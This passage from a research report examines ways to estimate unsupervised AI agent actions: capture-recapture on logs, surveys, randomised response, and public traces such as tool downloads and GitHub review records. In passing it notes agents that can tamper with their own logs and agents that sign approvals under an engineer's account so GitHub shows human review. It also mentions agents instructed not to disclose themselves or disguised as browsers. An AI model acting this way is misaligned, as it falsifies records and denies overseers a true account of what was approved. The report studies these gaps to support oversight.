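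With exact matching and records lost one at a time, about 95% of the intervals contained the true number. Several changes made the method fail:

| Problem | Intervals containing the true number |
|---|---|
| Matching by what an action did, on customer tickets | 89.3% |
| Matching by what an action did, on infrastructure tickets | 40.1% |
| A route that no log itemised | 75.9% |
| A log losing all the lines from one script together | 46.9% |
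| 20% more loss among actions that the end-state record couldn't show | 18.7% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 55.9% |

Matching actions by effect failed because different actions can have the same effect, which creates false overlap between the lists. One tool let the agent run a script of many operations in a single call. The agent used it for 86% of its 1,283 actions, but the two logs recorded only the calls, not the operations within them. When Theodoro added a record for each operation in a later analysis, 94.9% of the intervals contained the true number.

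The results for action-dependent loss and for blocks also come from analyses that Theodoro had not registered in advance. The result for action-dependent loss is especially worrying because more than 80% of the intervals were wrong, yet they were hardly any wider than before, so nothing in the output would have warned an analyst of the problem.

#### The live test

The fifth study used real failures of logging software. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions without sharing a counter. Each produced two telemetry logs, and the system's end state served as a third source. In the main condition, the test shut down both telemetry relays and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in no log.

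Theodoro combined the two telemetry logs into one list and compared it with the end-state record, using the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Theodoro also widened the intervals to allow for differences in loss between sessions. For example, if telemetry holds 300 actions, the end-state record holds 200, and 180 are in both, the two lists contain 320 distinct actions. The estimated total is 333, so about 13 actions are missing from both lists.

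The interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Another 23 of the 300 planned runs were excluded because they failed checks that they had worked as designed, mostly around when the laptop running the test went to sleep or was low on battery. If those 23 count as misses, the result is 269 of 300, or 90%. The uncertainty range for that figure, 86% to 93%, extends below the 90% standard. Later analysis found that 20 of the excluded runs had left complete records, and the interval contained the true number in 19 of them.

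The end-state record was essential. When Theodoro compared only the two telemetry logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Both logs had lost many of the same records in one outage, so they overlapped far more than independent logs would have.

In 223 of the 277 runs, the full method was also closer to the truth than a method based on gaps in the sequence numbers. That comparison favours capture-recapture somewhat, because the gap method couldn't use the end-state record.

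#### The six conditions

Theodoro derives six conditions for relying on the estimate:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If one does, the analyst should read the total from it.
2. The analyst can match records exactly, for example with an identifier that the agent can't change.
3. At least two logs itemise every route an action can take, and neither loses a whole batch at once.
4. One source is of a different kind from the others, such as a record of the end state.
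5. The actions that the telemetry logs lose together are as visible in that source as the other actions are.
6. The interval allows for records being lost in blocks.

Checking these conditions requires reviewing how the system is built, including which component writes each log and what could make several logs fail together. The estimate itself doesn't show whether the conditions hold. The fifth condition is hard to establish even with such a review. An end-state record shows a new supplier that is still in the accounts, but not one that an agent added and deleted an hour later. If the telemetry fails while the agent is making such temporary changes, the estimate will be too low.

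In the live test, the end-state record showed 59.6% of the actions that both telemetry logs had lost and 60.4% of the rest. These rates may be close partly because sessions started at different times, so a single outage affected different stages of the work. If every session had started together, the outage could have removed mostly early actions from the logs, and the end-state record was less likely to show those.

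The live result comes from one test system, with runs of about two minutes that reused the same sessions. The live test did not include agents tampering with their own logs, which they can do. Even when all six conditions hold, the method counts missing actions within one deployment, not deployments across an economy. The count includes supervised and harmless actions, so someone would still have to judge how many of the missing actions meet the case definition.

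### Why a whole population is harder

An engineer can add a log, attach identifiers and trace every route within one deployment, but across an economy the lists belong to different organisations, and nobody can review all the systems that produced them. A much larger share of actions may also be missing, so mistakes about dependence between the lists would cause larger errors in the estimated total. Doubling the number of unseen actions would have raised the total by about 7% in the live test, compared with 50% in the payments example.

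Estimates of modern slavery in the United Kingdom have the same difficulty. In 2014, the government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims, which the statistician Bernard Silverman had constructed from six overlapping lists using multiple systems estimation (capture-recapture with several lists). In *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2019) found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers. He proposed a Bayesian method that gave stable results on the data sets he examined.

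*On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) examined a five-list version of the estimate. The lists held 2,744 people, and the model estimated a total of 11,313 (95% interval 9,889 to 13,063), so about three quarters of the estimated victims appeared in no list.

Whitehead and colleagues also object to how the original analysis chose its model. It used the data to decide which pairs of lists were dependent, then calculated the interval as if these dependencies had been known from the start. They simulated 10,000 data sets with a known answer and repeated the procedure on each. Only 39.1% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. With a model that allowed for dependence between every pair, 94.4% did, but that model's interval on the real data was wide, from 6,155 to 20,761.

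Their other objection is that both models assume there are no three-way interactions. The original procedure, which adds terms to a simple model one at a time, selected none even when they included them as candidates. But an equally well-established procedure, which starts with all the two-way and three-way terms and removes them one at a time, kept two three-way interactions. The resulting estimate was 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485 that doesn't overlap the original interval. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for this purpose.

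Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* and, according to their critics' reply, described it as widely accepted. They also argued that the simulations should have treated the same pairs of lists as independent as the original model did. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2020) replied in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* that the method should work whatever the truth is. They accepted that newer intervals, which allow for the choice of model, were more promising. One of these, for the UK data, was 9,300 to 14,300. In a simulated example, though, the newer intervals contained the true value 90% of the time instead of 95%, and they still assumed no three-way interactions.

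The critics have the stronger case on the original interval, since their simulations show that it was much too narrow even if the model's other assumptions held. The data can't rule out their estimate of 5,552, though it isn't necessarily better than the original 11,313. In March 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the method for the time being, partly because of problems with the statistical model.

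The disagreement continues. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) calls the method the most cost-efficient and least biased way to estimate modern slavery as a whole in the UK. The University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, with which Silverman was affiliated when he wrote his 2019 paper, produced the review. It also found that the Home Office merges multiple referrals of the same person into one record, which makes sense for managing cases but removes the overlap that the method needs. A company that merges its agent logs to save space would also lose that overlap.

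Whitehead and colleagues raise two further problems that apply to agents. If agencies produced such estimates regularly, they would notice discrepancies between their lists and start to cooperate, which would make the lists dependent. Banks' and AI providers' lists would also become dependent if they exchanged fraud warnings. Victims may also travel in families or groups, so that finding one means finding them all. One administrator may turn off logging for all of an organisation's agents, so an interval that treats their payments as independent will be too narrow.

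Their alternative is to track the number of victims observed and allow for known changes in detection. For agents, the number of payments on at least one list is a minimum for the true total if the records are correct, but its trend is harder to interpret. A provider that turns telemetry on by default could double the number observed without any change in what agents do.

### Ranges that allow for dependence

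Instead of assuming that lists are independent, an analyst can state how dependent they might be and report every total consistent with that. If the odds ratio between two lists is between L and U, the payments example gives:

1,800 + L × 1,800 ≤ N ≤ 1,800 + U × 1,800

If payments in one list are more likely to be in the other, with an odds ratio of up to 3, the total is between 3,600 and 7,200. This range doesn't yet include random error.

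Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) develop this approach in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, and add methods for including random error. They applied it to people who inject drugs in Brussels. Three samples, from fieldwork, drug treatment centres and a crisis shelter, contained 306 different people. Standard three-list models estimated totals from 370 to 880. The fieldwork had begun with people chosen through treatment centres or syringe exchanges, so positive dependence between the samples was likely. With one of their two methods, different assumptions gave these 95% intervals:

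| Assumed odds ratio for every pair of lists | Estimated number of people |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 454 to 754 |
| 1 to 10 | 454 to 1,284 |
| 1/5 to 5 | 306 to 752 |
| 1/10 to 10 | 306 to 1,254 |

With three lists, each pair gives its own range, and the total has to lie within all of them. Comparing the ranges can narrow the estimate or expose a bad assumption. If every odds ratio in Brussels were between 1 and 3, the counts from fieldwork and treatment would imply at least 553 people, while those from fieldwork and the shelter would imply at most 409. No total satisfies both limits, so unless random error explains the gap, the assumption is wrong. Yet the formal interval under that assumption, 425 to 617, is narrower than the others and so looks more precise, even though the assumption fits the data worse. Analysts should therefore check the range from each pair before they report a combined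 interval.

Bounding the pairwise odds ratios is also more informative than bounding the three-way interaction. When Sun and colleagues allowed even a small three-way interaction, the interval ran from 493 to 2,057, and a larger one widened it to 375 to 4,608. Few people could say in advance what size of three-way interaction is reasonable. An odds ratio between two lists is easier to discuss because it describes how much an action's presence in one list changes its odds of being in the other.

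Theodoro tried a similar range on the live test after seeing the results. Allowing odds ratios from 1 to 1.5 produced intervals that averaged 40 actions wide and contained the true number in 271 of the 277 runs. This range was enough because the end-state record was nearly independent of the telemetry in most runs. No one knows whether providers' logs and banks' records are as close to independent.

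The organisations in a sentinel panel could help measure this dependence, because they can count all their own payments. Suppose they made 1,000 unsupervised payments, of which 400 are in the provider's log, 300 are in the banks' records and 150 are in both. That leaves 450 in neither, so the odds ratio is (150 × 450) / (250 × 150) = 1.8. Using this ratio in the earlier example would raise the estimate from 3,600 to 5,040. The analyst should still report a range around 1.8, since the panel doesn't represent everyone who uses agents.

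## Asking organisations and workers directly

Surveys can reach users of every provider, customers with zero data retention and people who use no agents, so they can supply the denominator that logs lack. A phone survey can also reach a hobbyist who runs an agent on a private model, keeps no records and may appear on no list. A random sample of organisations can serve as the reference sample for weighting a provider's log. Respondents may also know things the log doesn't show, such as whether a colleague checked a payment in another system.

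People can report only what they know, remember and are willing to admit. They are unlikely to remember how many tool calls an agent made last week. Most existing surveys avoid that problem by asking managers what they allow agents to do, but this doesn't measure what agents actually do.

### "Would allow", "can" and "does"

In August 2026, the cloud-services company Caylent published a survey about agents making changes in production, meaning the live systems that customers or staff rely on. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents make such changes autonomously, given the right safeguards. The same month, the technology news site VentureBeat asked its readers and panel members a similar question. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% said they already allow production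 changes without human review, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

VentureBeat's headline figure was higher, at 56%, because it also counts the 24% who are building towards unreviewed changes within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The figure was 75% in July. A company that drops such a plan lowers this figure without changing what any agent does.

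The fall is probably too large to be chance. About 118 of August's 140 respondents were at organisations with autonomous agents, so the margin of error on the 56% would be about 9 points if they were a random sample. The change in the mix of job roles doesn't explain the fall either. Final purchasing decision-makers rose from 44% to 53% of respondents, and their figure fell from 88% to 61%. If their shares were similar among respondents at organisations with autonomous agents, the figure for everyone else fell from about 65% to 50%. By Kitagawa's method, the change in mix would then have raised the overall figure by 1.5 points, while changes within the two groups would have lowered it by 20.5.

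That still doesn't show that companies changed their practices, because VentureBeat surveyed different self-selected people each month. Startup Kit Arabic's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports 66% for June, from 157 respondents. If that figure has the same base as the later ones, the share rose by 9 points and then fell by 19 within two months. Companies seldom rebuild their release systems that quickly, so the changes more likely reflect differences in who chose to answer.

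*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said their AI now decides and acts in some cases where a person would have had to sign off a year earlier. This result is widely quoted as 70% of organisations letting agents act without sign-off, but a company could truthfully say yes if it had dropped approval for one trivial action and kept it for a hundred important ones. Only about three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work. The article also quotes an executive from Illumio, which sells security software, on why companies put off restricting their agents.

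The research company Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Depending on the type of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems can either follow set rules without routine human checks or complete entire processes without a person's approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The types include predictive analytics and chatbots, so a respondent may be describing a sales forecast that updates itself every night. Pogorelec points out that the survey measures what managers believe is running.

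Darktrace, a security company, got a much lower figure by offering graded answers about AI in security operations centres, the teams that respond to cyberattacks. In its survey, 14% of security professionals said AI can act independently there, including taking some actions to fix problems, while 70% said it can act with human approval.

| Survey | Respondents | Share | What they described |
|---|---|---|---|
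| Caylent | Enterprise leaders | 98% | What they would permit, given safeguards |
| VentureBeat, headline | Readers at organisations with autonomous agents | 56% | Permission now, or a plan for it within a year |
| VentureBeat, current | The same readers | 32% | Permission now, for specific low-risk cases |
| Zorz | IT and security decision-makers | 70% | At least some permission that did not exist a year ago |
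| Vanson Bourne | Managers at large companies | 54% to 59% | What their AI systems can do |
| Darktrace | Security professionals | 14% | Independent action allowed in security operations |

These figures are useful as rough limits on how many organisations could have agents taking a particular kind of action unsupervised. They can't be entered into an estimate of prevalence, because none of them is a count of actions.

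Gravitee, a software company, estimated that there are 2.4 million fully autonomous agents by extrapolating from the answers of 750 executives. Such totals can be very sensitive to a few large answers. If one of the 750 executives typed 15,000 agents instead of 1,500, the average would rise by 18 agents per company. Across 10,000 companies, that would add 180,000 agents to the total. An agent count also doesn't measure how many actions the agents take or how serious those actions are.

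### Companies, systems and workers

Surveys of the same economy can give very different estimates of AI use because some count firms and others count workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three US surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Much of the gap arises because firms with at least 250 employees adopt AI more often, and they make up 0.9% of firms but 56% of employment.

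Choice of unit may also explain a large disagreement between two figures for banks and other financial firms, one a share of AI uses and the other a share of firms. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that only 2% of AI uses in the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) involved fully autonomous decisions. CIO Dive reports a June 2026 finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, that 62% of financial firms have deployed agents and 93% of those give them autonomy, which is about 58% of all financial firms. Both figures could be true even if nothing changed between the two dates. If each firm had 43 uses of AI and each use independently had a 2% chance of being autonomous, 58% of firms would have at least one autonomous use.

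Asking about one system at a time gives more informative answers. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) received 306 responses from people who build agents and kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said fewer than five.

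This suggests much closer supervision than the industry surveys do, but a short run can still include an unsupervised high-stakes action. For example, an agent that sends a payment at step six and reports to a person at step ten has made that payment unsupervised. The interviews help assess this risk because they describe what the agents could do. One team's agent could only read production systems and write bug reports for engineers. Other teams tested their agents' changes in an isolated copy before releasing them. Limits like these reduce the stakes of each step, however many steps the agent takes.

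Pan and colleagues recruited through a Berkeley summit, an online course and professional networks, so their respondents probably differ from ordinary companies. They present the results as evidence of how practitioners work and caution against treating them as fixed prevalence estimates. The survey closed in October 2025, before changes in default settings made human approval rarer.

Surveys are even more informative when researchers can compare answers with behaviour. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users to its Economic Index Survey and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to as many as 20 sessions each from May and June 2026. The published results are mainly about people's jobs and expectations. But researchers could use the same design to ask users how often they approve an agent's actions, then compare the answers with the permission records to see how far people misjudge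 their own supervision.

The survey can't serve as a reference sample for all agent users because it covers only Claude users with at least five sessions. About 30% of respondents have computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% of respondents are women.

### What official surveys ask

Government surveys have better samples than industry surveys, but they contain almost nothing about agents. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* mentions "virtual agents" only as an example of AI. Its closest question is whether AI performed a task an employee used to do. In September 2026, the bureau proposed repeating its extra AI questions with minor changes and asking three AI questions regularly. According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), the three concern generative AI use and AI's effects on total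 and new employees.

On June 15, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) sent businesses questions about which types of AI they use, how extensively they use them and what share of staff use them. The questions don't mention agents or human review. EU countries conduct a harmonised survey, and Eurostat publishes the results. The Irish version, CSO's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), has one option for AI "automating different workflows or assisting in decision-making", so a firm whose agent pays bills and a firm whose software draws charts for managers would both select it.

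The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked about oversight in its *AI Adoption Research*, a phone survey of 3,500 businesses conducted between February and May 2025 and weighted by size and sector. Among businesses using AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of its outputs or decisions, and 2% reported none. These answers mostly describe people reading generated text, since 85% of these businesses used AI for language tasks and only 7% used agentic AI.

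Even if the interviewers had asked separately about agents, too few of the businesses used them to give a precise estimate. About 16% of businesses used AI, so agent users were roughly 1.1% of all businesses, or perhaps 45 of those interviewed. A result of 50% from 45 businesses has a margin of error of about 15 points. The sample also excluded health, education and public administration, where many high-stakes actions would occur.

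At that rate, researchers would need nearly 90,000 interviews to find 1,000 businesses with agents. Agent use has grown since early 2025, but adding questions to a large existing survey would still be far cheaper than starting a new one. The Census Bureau, for example, receives about 20,000 survey responses every two weeks. Financial regulators could also add questions to their surveys. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England are already working on an updated survey.

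Statisticians would have to settle on the wording early. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stoped asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. Reported use in manufacturing rose from about 5% to 12%. A similar change to a question about agents could shift the results in a way that looks like a sudden loss of human control, unless the statisticians gave both versions to random halves of the sample for a while.

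### When managers don't know

Many workers use AI without their employer's knowledge. ONS found in mid-2026 that 55% of UK employees and self-employed people used AI for work or education, while only 35% of businesses with at least ten employees reported using it. The two figures measure different things, but US data show a gap in the same direction. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function and 23% had workers who used it in their tasks. Some of those workers were in firms that had not formally adopted AI.

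Managers may know even less about how closely anyone supervises an agent. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84% of security leaders said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports a survey by the security company Rubrik in which 23% of more than 1,600 leaders claimed full visibility of their agents, a figure Rubrik thinks is probably too high. Executives may also be less accurate than their staff. In the Darktrace survey, 18% of executives believed that AI could act independently in security operations, compared with 14% of all respondents.

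Surveys should let managers answer "do not know". Allen notes that about 10% or 11% of businesses in the Census Bureau's survey did so. Analysts often drop these answers, and so assume that firms that don't know resemble firms that do. Manski's bounds avoid that assumption by allowing for every answer the uninformed firms could have given.

A better design would be to interview a manager and several randomly chosen workers at each organisation. Managers can describe the rules and official deployments, and workers can describe what they do. Differences between the two accounts help to measure shadow use, which is use that the employer doesn't know about or hasn't approved.

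### Letting people admit it safely

Workers may hide that they let an agent skip a required approval, especially if their employer forwarded the survey. Anonymity helps only if workers trust it. Social scientists have developed several survey methods that prevent even the interviewer from learning whether a particular person did so.

#### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. In one common version, each worker privately rolls a die before answering this question: "In the past month, did you let an AI agent take an action at work that your employer's rules say a person must approve first?" Workers who roll a one say yes and those who roll a six say no, whatever the truth. Everyone else answers truthfully. Because only the worker sees the roll, a "yes" doesn't prove that they broke the rules.

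Let y be the share who say yes and t the true share. One sixth say yes because of the die, and two thirds answer truthfully:

y = 1/6 + 2/3 × t, so t = (y − 1/6) / (2/3)

If 360 of 1,200 workers say yes, y is 30% and t is (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 20%. The standard error is also divided by two thirds:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,200) / (2/3) = 0.020

The margin of error is therefore 3.9 points, compared with 2.3 points for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 3,500 workers. The cost is much greater for rare behaviour, because the die produces the same number of false answers however few true ones there are:

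| True share | Margin, honest direct answers | Margin, randomised response | Respondents needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 points | 3.9 points | 3 times as many |
| 5% | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 8 times as many |
| 1% | 0.6 points | 3.2 points | 33 times as many |

Randomised response gives less precise estimates than direct questions, but the loss is worthwhile when many people would otherwise lie. If 20% of workers had left an agent unsupervised and only half of them admitted it when asked directly, the result would be 10% however many people answered. But if the true share were 1%, a randomised-response survey of 1,200 workers couldn't distinguish it from zero.

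The method also fails if people ignore the die. Some innocent workers who roll a one may refuse to say yes because it feels like a confession. If a fifth of the innocent workers who roll a one say no, the estimate drops from 20% to 16%.

#### List experiments

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide workers into two groups and give one group four ordinary statements, such as "I used AI to write an email last week". The other group gets the same four plus "I let an agent skip a required approval". Workers report only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.7 and 1.9, the difference implies that 20% of workers let an agent skip a required approval.

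This method is easier to explain than rolling a die but less precise. With 600 workers in each group and a standard deviation of about one statement, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Workers also lose their protection if all five statements are true of them, so the researchers need ordinary statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

#### Network scale-up

Network scale-up estimates the size of a hidden group by asking people about their acquaintances instead of themselves. Researchers ask each respondent how many people they know and how many of those belong to the group. Suppose 1,000 software engineers know an average of 50 other engineers each, and report that 1,000 of these acquaintances run unsupervised agents at home. That is 2% of 50,000 acquaintances, which implies 10,000 people in a profession of 500,000.

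Network scale-up, which asks people about their acquaintances, could reach hobbyists who would never answer a survey, but it works only if their acquaintances know about the behaviour. If people know about only half of the unsupervised agents their acquaintances run, an estimate of 2% means the true share is 4%. Friends may well know that someone has a trading agent but not whether it asks for approval. The method is therefore better suited to counting people who run private agents than to measuring how they supervise them.

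All three methods address unwillingness to answer, so they don't help when respondents lack the information. For example, a manager who doesn't know that an agent is deleting records can't report it, even if a die roll keeps individual answers private.

### Three questions that fit the case definition

To match the case definition, a survey has to ask about real actions, their possible consequences and what happened before they took effect. Researchers could put these questions to the person who runs an agent:

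1. "In the past seven days, how many times did AI agents you are responsible for do each of these things outside a test: send a payment; change or delete a record that other people rely on; send a message outside your organisation; change a live system? Please use your records if you can."
2. "Please find the last of these actions before [a randomly chosen time in the past week]. If the agent had made a plausible mistake, what could have happened? Little or no harm; some harm that someone could have undone in time; more than trivial harm that nobody could practically undo; serious harm to someone; don't know."
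3. "What happened before that action took effect? A person approved it; a person was watching and could have stopped it; a standing rule allowed it; another AI system checked it; nothing checked it; don't know."

An action counts as a case if the respondent chooses either of the two most serious options in the second question and reports no human review or monitoring in the third. Respondents should be able to select several answers to the third question, since a person may approve an action that an AI system has already checked.

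The random time matters because agents may run under supervision during the day and alone at night. If interviewers phoned in the afternoon and asked about the latest action, they would mostly hear about supervised actions.

Analysts also need the counts from the first question to estimate the share of actions that were unsupervised. Suppose one respondent's agent took a single action, with approval, and another's took 99 actions, of which the one selected had no approval. Weighting the two respondents equally gives an estimate of 50% unsupervised. Weighting them by number of actions gives 99%, though with so few respondents the result would depend heavily on which action the random time selected.

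Before using the questions widely, researchers should ask a random subset of respondents for the approval record of the chosen action. The results would show how often people wrongly remember a review, and analysts could use them to correct the other answers. A separate random group could answer the industry's usual question about whether an organisation's agents "can" act without review. Comparing the groups would show how many of the organisations that permit unsupervised action had any in the past week.

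## Evidence left outside the providers' systems

Surveys depend on what people remember and admit, and logs depend on what providers collect and share. Agents also leave traces that researchers can study without anyone's cooperation, such as downloads of the tools they use, the code they write in public projects, their visits to websites and public reports of their mistakes. Epidemiologists similarly test wastewater for viruses, which infected people shed whether or not they see a doctor. Public traces are less complete than wastewater, which covers nearly everyone in a city, because an agent that pays bills inside a company may leave none.

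### Downloads of tools for agents

Many agents use other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. A developer publishes a small program called an MCP server, which offers agents one or more tools. A calendar server, for example, might have one tool that reads appointments and another that adds them. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, for public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026, and found 19,388 with 177,436 tools.

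An AI model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human checkers agreed with about 80% of the model's labels. To approximate use, Stein collected monthly download counts for the 3,854 servers that appeared in two large software registries. By this measure, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Servers for software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads.

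The rise from 27% to 65% depends on Stein's decision to count each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If people downloaded a search server with one perception tool 10,000 times and a browser server with 20 action tools 1,000 times, action tools would make up 20,000 of 30,000 uses, or 67%. The browser server would account for only 9% of downloads. A few popular servers with many tools could therefore produce much of the increase.

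Downloads also don't show whether an agent ever called a tool. A company that sets up a fresh virtual machine for its agent every night may record 30 downloads a month even if the agent never uses the server. An engineer who installs the same server once on a laptop records one download, even if the agent then calls it thousands of times. Servers that run remotely may need no download at all. Downloads also don't show who is using the tool or whether a person approves each call. The 65% figure describes what people install for their agents, not the share of actions that nobody reviews.

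In Stein's data, the number of public servers that can execute payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so payments may not have become a larger part of what agents can do. The absolute number still matters to a financial regulator, because agents now have many more ways to send money. Stein also found a trend towards cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse. The UK AI Security Institute, where Stein works, developed this monitoring partly with the Bank of England.

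Published tools can reveal a new use before providers' own products do. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a built-in calendar tool and eight months before OpenAI did. This advantage may not last. The shift to general-purpose tools makes downloads less informative, because someone who downloads a browser tool could be using it to read the news or to buy shares. Agents may also start writing their own tools when they need them, without publishing them. Of the servers created in February 2026, 62% already showed signs that an AI agent had helped to write them, up from 6% in January 2025.

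### Signatures in public code

Coding agents leave more direct evidence because many of them sign their work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, list traces to search for on GitHub, such as instruction files with names like CLAUDE.md and commits (saved sets of changes) that name an agent as co-author. In October 2025, they estimated that 15% to 19% of projects had such traces. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which covers 128,018 projects, puts the share at 22% to 29%, and a rerun of the analysis in April 2026 gave 26% to 33%.

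Developers use agents far more in newer projects. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found signs of agent use in 72% to 76% of 12,794 projects created after August 2025. In 41% of the new projects, agents had helped with more than a fifth of the commits, compared with 21% of the older ones. The new projects are unusual, though, because each had at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within a few months of its creation, and many are themselves tools for AI agents.

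Repeating the same search on the older projects shows fairly well how the number that have tried an agent changes over time. It is less reliable for estimating how many still use one, because a signed commit stays in a project's history after the developers stop using agents.

Many agents also leave no signature. More than 40% of the projects with some sign of an agent had no sign of one in their commits, since developers can turn signing off and some instruct their agents never to sign. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to code that sets up servers and other infrastructure, and counted 27,842 proposed changes from "silent" agents and 10,779 from "disclosed" ones. A search for disclosed agents would have found only 28% of the total. Projects accepted 87% of the silent agents' changes and 76% of the disclosed agents', so the disclosed agents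 don't represent the rest.

### What code repositories reveal about supervision

A commit shows the finished change but not how closely anyone supervised the agent that made it. Configuration files can show more, because some list the actions an agent may take without asking. Researchers could track how often public projects grant broad permissions, although they would miss settings that developers keep elsewhere.

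Pull requests offer evidence about review. A pull request is a proposed change that others can examine before someone merges it into the project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Their counts give these shares:

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | Reviewed by a person, with or without AI |
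|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| By agents, in projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| By people, in projects with both kinds | 5,574 | 35% | 35% | 31% |

In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed about 30% of each, so the 61% does not necessarily mean that developers neglect agents' work in particular. The choice of projects affects the result much more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

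*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a much lower figure. In the average project, 34.5% of agents' pull requests were merged without human review, compared with 30.5% of people's. The share of agents' pull requests that lack human review therefore ranges from a third to five sixths, depending on how researchers choose projects and count reviews. Even the lowest figure may overstate how many meet the case definition, because a developer can read an agent's change on their own computer before it becomes a pull request, and GitHub doesn't record that.

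Repository records can also show human approval that never happened. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a three-engineer financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. Agents were involved in at least 657 of them, or 84%, but only 229 were explicitly marked as involving an agent. Counting only the marked requests would have put agents' share at 29%.

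From October 3, 2026, the company required someone other than the author to approve every change to its main code. GitHub's records show that all 263 merges made this way, excluding those by automated bots, met the rule. But in 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as Manji's own. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. The share of merges that a person approved could therefore be as low as 73%, although GitHub shows 100%. Manji could discover this only because the company had saved the agents' transcripts.

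### Agents visiting websites

Websites can recognise some agents by the software name included in each page request, but these visits leave little to analyse. According to *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent's session may produce only one or two requests at a documentation site, because the agent fetches a whole page at once and never clicks or scrolls.

How easily a site can recognise an agent also depends on which company made the agent. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) counted visits by ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity in one website's logs, including only those verified by Cloudflare, the site's network provider. Nearly all came from ChatGPT, less than 0.2% from Claude and none from Perplexity. These shares may partly reflect whose visits Cloudflare could verify, so they would be a poor basis for comparing how much people use each assistant.

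Some operators have good reason to hide their agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that a fifth to a quarter of sites turn away an agent that declares itself, so anyone who needs the agent to finish its task may make it look like an ordinary browser. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a way to identify web agents from several kinds of technical and behavioural clues combined, which might help to find some of the hidden ones.

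None of these four studies measures agents' share of web traffic, and fetching a page is rarely a high-stakes action. Records of orders and submitted forms would be more useful. An online shop could count the purchases that recognised agents make each week and how much they spend. If the shop and the provider shared an identifier, analysts could also use both sets of records for capture-recapture. But the shop, like a bank, would not know whether a person had approved each purchase.

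### Testing incident counts against mandatory reports

Incident databases contain only actions that go wrong and that somebody reports. Self-driving cars are a rare case where the resulting bias can be measured, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and the miles their cars drove every year.

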